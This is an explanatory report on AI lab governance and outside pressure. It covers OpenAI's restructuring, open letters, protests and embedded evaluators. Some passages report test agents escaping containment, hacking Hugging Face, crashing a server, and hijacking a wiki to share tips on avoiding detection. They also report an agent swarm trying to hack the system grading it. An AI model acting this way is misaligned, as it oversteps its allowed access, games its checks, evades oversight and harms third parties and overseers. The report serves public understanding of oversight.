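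It seems less likely that OpenAI dismissed them just for their opinions. One of their main concerns was *monitorability*, the ability to check what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They say OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly expressed the same concern, and that senior people had supported Balesni's efforts to get several labs to agree on limits. The disagreement appears to have been about how much staff could tell outsiders while pursuing aims the company said it shared. The third Right to Warn principle doesn't settle that question, because it lets staff take concerns to an independent organisation only if they protect trade secrets, and the company is the first to decide what counts as a trade secret.

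Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar, earlier case. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Two disputed cases don't establish a policy of retaliation, but they could still make employees more careful about what they say.

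### What the three asked for

In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators in the company and not use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR. They also wanted it to preserve monitorability and not go ahead with developments that would reduce it further. Finally, they asked it to affirm publicly that staff could raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

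OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with all three and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators, including METR, so the outcome the three feared most did not happen. The letter did not prompt the original promise, which Altman had made on 12 September, before the dismissals. But it may have made the promise harder to abandon, since cutting METR off a few weeks later would have appeared to confirm the accusation.

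Agreeing with the second recommendation required little sacrifice from OpenAI, because its October statements did not name any model design it would give up. If a harder-to-monitor design turned out to be much more capable, following the recommendation would mean holding back a product that a rival might release.

The three were at least able to publish their letter. Under the exit terms OpenAI used before May 2024, criticising the company like this could have cost them their vested equity. But neither the end of those terms nor SB 53 would necessarily have protected their jobs. They probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since they worked on the risks it addresses, but the law protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and METR is an outside evaluator. An employee can still lose their job for telling an outside evaluator more than the company wanted, even when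 the company invited the evaluator in.

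## Who controls OpenAI: the staff revolt of 2023 and the restructuring of 2025

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. No other lab's staff are known to have won so large a concession, but OpenAI's employees won it against the board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. When OpenAI later planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, former employees and other critics helped preserve part of that control.

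### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment. The company capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times what they put in.

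OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission. This matters for safety decisions because delaying a model for more testing can cost a lab a lot of money. The board could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote to stop it.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire both men to run a new AI research team.

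That day OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signatories said they might otherwise join the two men at Microsoft, which they said had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the six directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

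The share of staff who signed made this a different kind of threat from the Maven petition, which about one in twenty Google employees had signed. The board couldn't replace nine-tenths of OpenAI's employees, or satisfy a few of the most valuable ones and ignore the rest. It had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but if the signatories had left, whoever it chose would have had almost no staff.

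Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. People who resign in protest usually have to find new jobs individually, and the project they leave continues without them. But OpenAI's staff could have moved together to a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to much of its technology. Business Insider later reported that many employees hadn't wanted to work for Microsoft, but the board couldn't be sure of that.

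Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and a mass departure would have made the shares nearly worthless. The sale went ahead after Altman returned. Money helps explain why so many employees signed, because even those with no strong view of Altman had a reason to want him back. It can't explain every signature, since many employees admired Altman and thought the board had endangered years of their work.

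The evidence is mixed on whether the staff revolt stopped a board that was trying to make OpenAI more cautious about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety.

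The old board also didn't give the staff, Microsoft or the public a specific reason for firing Altman, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they couldn't check. Toner said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That may justify hiding the plan, but not withholding the reasons once the firing was announced. If the board had published its evidence that Friday, it might have kept enough of the staff to survive. Even so, the revolt showed that the nonprofit's control depended on the consent of employees, most of whom would gain if the company made more money.

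### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its company into a public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic uses, and ending the nonprofit's control of it. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own a minority stake and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

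Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owned a rival lab, was already suing the company for abandoning its mission. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI refused, but the bid made it harder for the company to justify giving the nonprofit a stake of roughly $30 billion, which it was reportedly considering.

Three other interventions followed in April. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, filed a brief in Musk's case arguing that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. They could say so openly partly because OpenAI had released former staff from its non-disparagement terms a year earlier. Then more than 30 people,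 including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and ten former OpenAI employees, published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the restructuring.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It still planned to remove the profit caps, and it left open how much control the nonprofit would have in practice.

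### Why two officials mattered

The letters were hard for OpenAI to ignore because they were also addressed to state attorneys general. Under American law, generally only a state's attorney general, not a member of the public, can sue a charity for straying from its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held its assets in California, so Jennings and Bonta could each have gone to court to block the plan. Even a lawsuit that only delayed the plan could have been expensive, because the investment company SoftBank could cut its funding of OpenAI by billions of dollars if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

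OpenAI answered the April petition in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which it addressed to Bonta. It accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

Both investigations were under way well before the April letters, so the critics didn't start them. Jennings had begun her review more than a year before it ended in October 2025, and Bonta's investigation had taken a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials and doesn't mention the campaign. Officials have an incentive to claim credit, but OpenAI also credited the two of them.

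The attorneys general probably forced the change, and the critics probably influenced what they asked for. The former employees knew how OpenAI had described its structure to recruits, and the open letter set out a legal argument that two busy public offices could use. After such a public campaign, a settlement that left the nonprofit powerless would also have embarrassed both officials. OpenAI took its opponents seriously enough to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was funding them. But Jennings and Bonta might have demanded much the same terms even if nobody had written to them.

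### The terms of October 2025

On 28 October the two attorneys general announced that they would not object to a revised plan under which the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, would control the new public benefit corporation. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, the campaigners behind the open letter, compares the result with what came before, and most of this table is based on it.

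| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of management | Only the rights of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
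| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus rights to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The safety terms are in California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that OpenAI signed with Bonta's office:

- In safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
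- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
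- Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

Altman was a member of the committee when it began in May 2024, according to OpenAI (2024), and left that September. Before the agreement, OpenAI could have abolished the committee or put him back on it. The agreement made both much harder. Google removed its pledge on weapons by editing a web page, but OpenAI needs the attorney general's written consent to end this agreement, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it.

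### What the critics did not get

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost control over everything outside safety and security, such as lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. It also lost the right to govern AGI, which the campaigners considered central to OpenAI's founding purpose. They worried too that the Foundation would have a reason to prefer speed to caution, because it gets more shares if the share price rises tenfold within 15 years.

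A commentary in CalMatters (2025) had urged the attorneys general to transfer the charitable assets to a "fully independent nonprofit". Instead, the Foundation holds a stake in the company it oversees, and at the time of the settlement all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must attend an annual training session on their separate duties, which seems a modest remedy for the conflict of interest.

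The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, but it lasted five days. The settlement did not reduce the staff's power to overturn such a decision again. It also gave other shareholders a new power to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

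The nonprofit's powers depend on a special class of shares, which its board could give up. OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and investors may press the board to give up those special shares.

### How the arrangement has worked

The best evidence that the committee has changed release dates is the testimony of its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. The public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter had chaired the committee since September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the settlement.

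The events that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 are less encouraging. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. The agreement covers the development of models as well as their release, so these decisions were within the committee's remit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about them in time. A committee that reviews models shortly before release can easily miss what happens during training.

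It may also lack staff, since its members are part-time directors and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Under the settlement, however, the nonprofit is supposed to check whether the company ensures safety.

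OpenAI has met the requirement for a second independent director. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, to its board and safety committee. When it announced the appointment, the Foundation credited the two attorneys general with strengthening its governance. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. But Christiano has the expertise to question the company's technical staff, which may matter more than a third or fourth independent director would.

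Critics have kept lobbying Bonta, the official who can act. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). On 16 November Bonta sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He used California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to ordinary businesses, rather than his special authority over charities.

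Bonta's complaint also casts doubt on how much his office has learned from the regular meetings. The California Department of Justice says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas about the incidents with "just a smattering of publicly available information". Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI is supposed to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026), the company says that it has engaged constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop testing models so dangerously. Such an order would bind the company whatever its safety committee decided.

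## Open letters and protests from outside asking labs to stop or slow down

California's attorney general can sue OpenAI, but most people who want AI labs to slow down can only ask them to. Since 2023 they have asked through open letters, marches, blockades and hunger strikes. No lab has stopped its main work in response. The demand was large, and the campaigners had few customers or employees they could withdraw to back it up. Defenders of the letters say the letters worked indirectly.

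### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, who would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio were among the 31,810 people who eventually signed.

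OpenAI's Sam Altman replied in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Business Today (2023), he agreed with parts of it and pointed out that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5. In May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months, and in June he said it was still looking for the new ideas GPT-5 would need (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023).

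If Altman was right, OpenAI did roughly what the letter asked, but this was not a concession. The company never agreed to a pause, nobody outside the company could verify one, and its own schedule explains the delay. It also kept adding to GPT-4, which Altman said raised safety issues that the letter had "totally left out".

The other labs carried on. Google was already training Gemini, which it released that December and described as better than GPT-4 on most tests. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Musk announced a new lab of his own, xAI. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) concluded that the "so-called pause was more like a firing gun." The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, conceded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that the race had intensified.

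Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed competition, according to The Decoder, because a lab that stopped alone would lose ground to the others. The signatories had asked all the labs to stop together, but the labs had no way to make binding promises or check that they were kept.

Anthropic came closest to agreeing, but its promise was conditional. On 19 September 2023, three days before the six months ran out, it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which said it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Other labs later published similar policies. The letter may have encouraged these policies, but the British government was also asking labs for safety policies before its AI summit that November, and Anthropic did not credit the letter.

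These promises have since weakened. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. In a Future of Life Institute assessment that July, reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

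### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI vastly more capable than humans, until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later passed 134,000.

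No major lab gave up the goal of building superintelligence. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team and promised that it would keep the technology under human control. Meta had already named its AI division Superintelligence Labs.

The labs' inaction is weak evidence of whether the statement worked, because only governments can impose a ban. No government has done so. Still, the signatories could point to public support. In a US poll quoted in the comments on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), almost two-thirds of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% favoured the current fast, unregulated development. But people can hold that view without caring enough to change their vote or cancel a subscription.

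### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety singled out the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

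*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the number at more than 1,000 five days later. That is a small fraction of the earlier totals, but the range of signatories is unusual. Leaders of PauseAI, a group that wants development halted, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up.

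The wording helped to hold this coalition together. The signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". People who want less regulation could take that to mean rules that burden smaller rivals, while safety campaigners could take it to mean rules that are too weak. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety itself complains that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. Some signatories, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company, also have commercial reasons to criticise Anthropic.

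Anthropic told Fortune that it wanted to create a "race to the top on safety" and that it remained true to that vision (Beatrice Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). The company has announced no change in response. The share offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed their first day about 17% above the offer price.

Investors had little time to react, since banks usually collect orders for weeks before trading begins. By 28 November Anthropic's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, but we can't attribute any of that fall to the statement, because an event study needs a record of earlier trading and Anthropic's shares had none.

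The signatories asked other people to reject what Anthropic was doing but demanded nothing specific of the company, so it had no obvious way to concede. If campaigns like this work, they work through reputation, and Anthropic has more of a reputation for safety to lose than its rivals do. It came first in the July assessment, though with only a C+. Like the admired companies in King's boycott data, Anthropic is likely to attract coverage even if other labs behave worse. The risk is that other companies learn to make fewer promises about safety, because promises attract this kind of criticism.

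### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in spring 2023. The group wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that these models are safe, and it keeps its protests legal. StopAI, which began in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them.

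In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for about a month and demanded that the company stop developing more powerful AI and help end the race. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind. Trazzi stopped after a week for health reasons, and Sheremet stopped after about two weeks.

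The London strikers asked for much less. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing more advanced models if every other major lab agreed to do the same. This avoids the problem that defeated the pause letter, because a company that makes such a promise loses nothing unless its rivals stop too.

Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands. Google DeepMind told reporters that safety had always been a priority. But in January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he answered, "I think so," which was close to what the strikers had wanted him to say. This is weak evidence that they changed his mind, because he had already spoken in favour of international coordination and an interview answer doesn't commit Google to anything. The strike may have made the interviewer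 more likely to ask the question.

Later protests were larger but still small. A few hundred people marched past AI companies' London offices in February 2026. In March, about 200 walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked each chief executive for the same conditional promise. On the day of Anthropic's share offering, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

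None of the companies is known to have made the conditional promise. In July 2026, lab employees tried to address the coordination problem by asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026).

These numbers are far below the 4,500 Google employees who petitioned for layoff protections, and a company can easily continue its work with 200 people protesting outside. A small protest can still get into the news, and Greenpeace influenced Coca-Cola with a poster rather than a crowd. But Coca-Cola could sell the same drinks from machines that used another gas, whereas a lab has no substitute for its next model.

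### Google's late safety report

PauseAI also tried a much narrower demand. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played in testing. PauseAI accused Google of breaking this promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in stages:

- **25 March 2025:** Google released the model as "experimental". Within days anyone could use it free of charge.
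- **16 April:** It published a six-page *model card*, a summary of what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Critics said the card contained very little about safety.
- **28 April:** It published a fuller version, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them.
- **17 June:** It declared the model generally available and published a longer technical report.

In June PauseAI held a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's London office, with about 60 people. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter that PauseAI organised. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise and asked it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and name the outsiders who tested its models.

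Google said it was keeping its commitments. It told Time magazine the names of three of the outside testers, and said Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release. The Seoul text sets no deadline, so whether Google broke the promise depends partly on the "experimental" label. That label is a poor excuse for a delay of more than three weeks, because the public could already use the model and was exposed to whatever risks it posed.

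Google has since been quicker to publish safety information. In November 2025 it published a model card and a separate safety report when it released Gemini 3 Pro, as the campaigners had wanted. This would have taken Google little extra work, since it had to run the tests anyway.

The letter may not have caused the change. When Google released another model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August, it published the model card the same day, four weeks before the parliamentarians wrote. It had also just agreed to a European code of practice that requires a safety report on each of the most advanced models. The June protest came before both, but so did months of criticism from researchers and journalists. Google has not said why it changed its practice. The campaign probably made it more awkward for Google to publish late again, and the European rules gave it a stronger reason to publish on time.

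### Whether the letters worked indirectly

Six months after the pause letter, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. He could have been redefining success after the demand failed, but there is evidence that many signatories thought the same at the time. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed 37 early signatories in 2023. Few of them expected a pause, and many had signed to draw attention to how fast the companies were moving.

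In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The letter appeared in the middle of that period, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT just before the first survey, and tens of millions of people tried it over the following months. Without a comparison group that never heard of the letter, nobody can separate its effect from ChatGPT's. The share was still about 50% in 2025.

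The evidence of an effect on lawmakers is more direct. In April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament who were negotiating the EU's AI law published a reply to the pause letter. They shared some of its concerns but thought parts of it were alarmist, and they called for a global summit and rules for very powerful AI. That June, the Parliament added obligations for such models to its draft. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) cites the stronger draft, congressional hearings and White House meetings as progress. But European lawmakers had already had to reconsider their draft because of ChatGPT, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who signed the letter, said in the same document that no new laws had passed.

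Laws came later, and none requires the pause the signatories wanted. The EU finished its AI law in 2024, and California passed SB 53 in 2025. Both make the largest developers assess and disclose serious risks. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025.

Some evidence supports the claim that the pause letter made later statements easier to sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it. Fortune (2023) noted that many of the leading signatories had not signed the pause letter. But they may have signed the later statement mainly because it required nothing of them.

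Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the lab Inflection AI, thought the pause letter had done harm. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and said they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. The chief executives' signatures two months after the letter suggest that any such loss did not stop them from discussing extreme risks in public, though it may have made them less willing to discuss a pause, which is harder to observe.

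### Radical protest and moderate groups

Hunger strikes and blockades could help more moderate campaigners by making them look reasonable, or hurt them by making the whole cause look extreme. Sociologists call the first a *positive radical flank effect*. Most research on it has studied other movements.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. In online experiments, 2,772 people read about invented animal rights and climate groups. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in its movement used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, but not when the other group had radical aims and used ordinary tactics. If the result carries over to AI, StopAI's blockades would increase support for PauseAI more than StopAI's demand for a permanent ban does.

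Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not change measurably. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so other events that month could explain part of this small rise.

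Radical tactics can still damage the group that uses them. In experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less after reading about its more extreme protests, because they saw the protesters as immoral and identified with them less. Both findings can be true, but a moderate group benefits only if people can distinguish it from the radical one. That may be harder for PauseAI and StopAI, which have similar names and criticise the same companies. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with StopAI, which said it remained committed to nonviolence. People who confused the two groups could have blamed PauseAI.

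All three studies measured what people thought of campaigners, not whether a company changed its behaviour, so they offer only indirect evidence about labs. A blockade would help slow AI development in this way only if it increased support for a moderate group and that support led lawmakers or executives to act. The small effect Ostarek found concerns only the first step.

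## The 2026 employee letter on slowing AI and the promise of outside evaluators

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Less than seven weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Staff pressure may not have produced these promises, since the letter didn't mention evaluators and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it himself.

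### The break-in at Hugging Face

The week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into another company's systems, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That company was Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

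Researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German programming wiki in an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on avoiding detection.

These incidents exposed a gap in outside testing. Until recently, external evaluators usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who see only the finished model also can't check the company procedures that affect the risk, such as whether monitors cover every place where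 a model is running.

### What the signatories asked for

The signatories asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. They wrote that the leading labs believed they could be close to this point, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody could slow everyone at once. The signatories did not list the tools, but these would presumably include a way to check what rivals are training.

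The employees who signed the 2026 letter wanted the option to slow down later. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They also asked nothing of their own employers. A lab could endorse this letter and change nothing, which was not true of the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the 2026 letter on the day it came out.

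The modest request also helps explain who signed. The list later reached 1,171 names, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Some of these people make safety decisions themselves, so the letter was only partly outside pressure. ABC7 Los Angeles reported that Meta declined to comment, even though its chief scientist had signed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast released that day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

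Some signatories wanted more than the shared statement. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. A promise to slow down is hard to trust if no outsider can check it, so embedded evaluators could be a first part of such coordination. His comment is closer than the statement to what the labs promised in September.

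The organisers may have started work on the letter before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The letter doesn't mention it, and collecting more than a thousand signatures at competing companies within a week would have been difficult. The news probably made people more willing to sign.

### Two promises and a list of conditions

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI down: it had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

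Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading lab would give embedded evaluators ongoing access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other labs. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting the training of new models.

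The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks. Nolan reported that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

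Altman made a similar promise the same day. Independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Evaluators responded within a week with conditions. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter signed by dozens of people, among them Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists what they wanted:

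- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors
- access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish, and protection against retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each lab.

The coalition's members had an interest in the outcome, since they would be doing the work. But the letter gave everyone else a standard for judging the labs, which Altman's short promise had not done.

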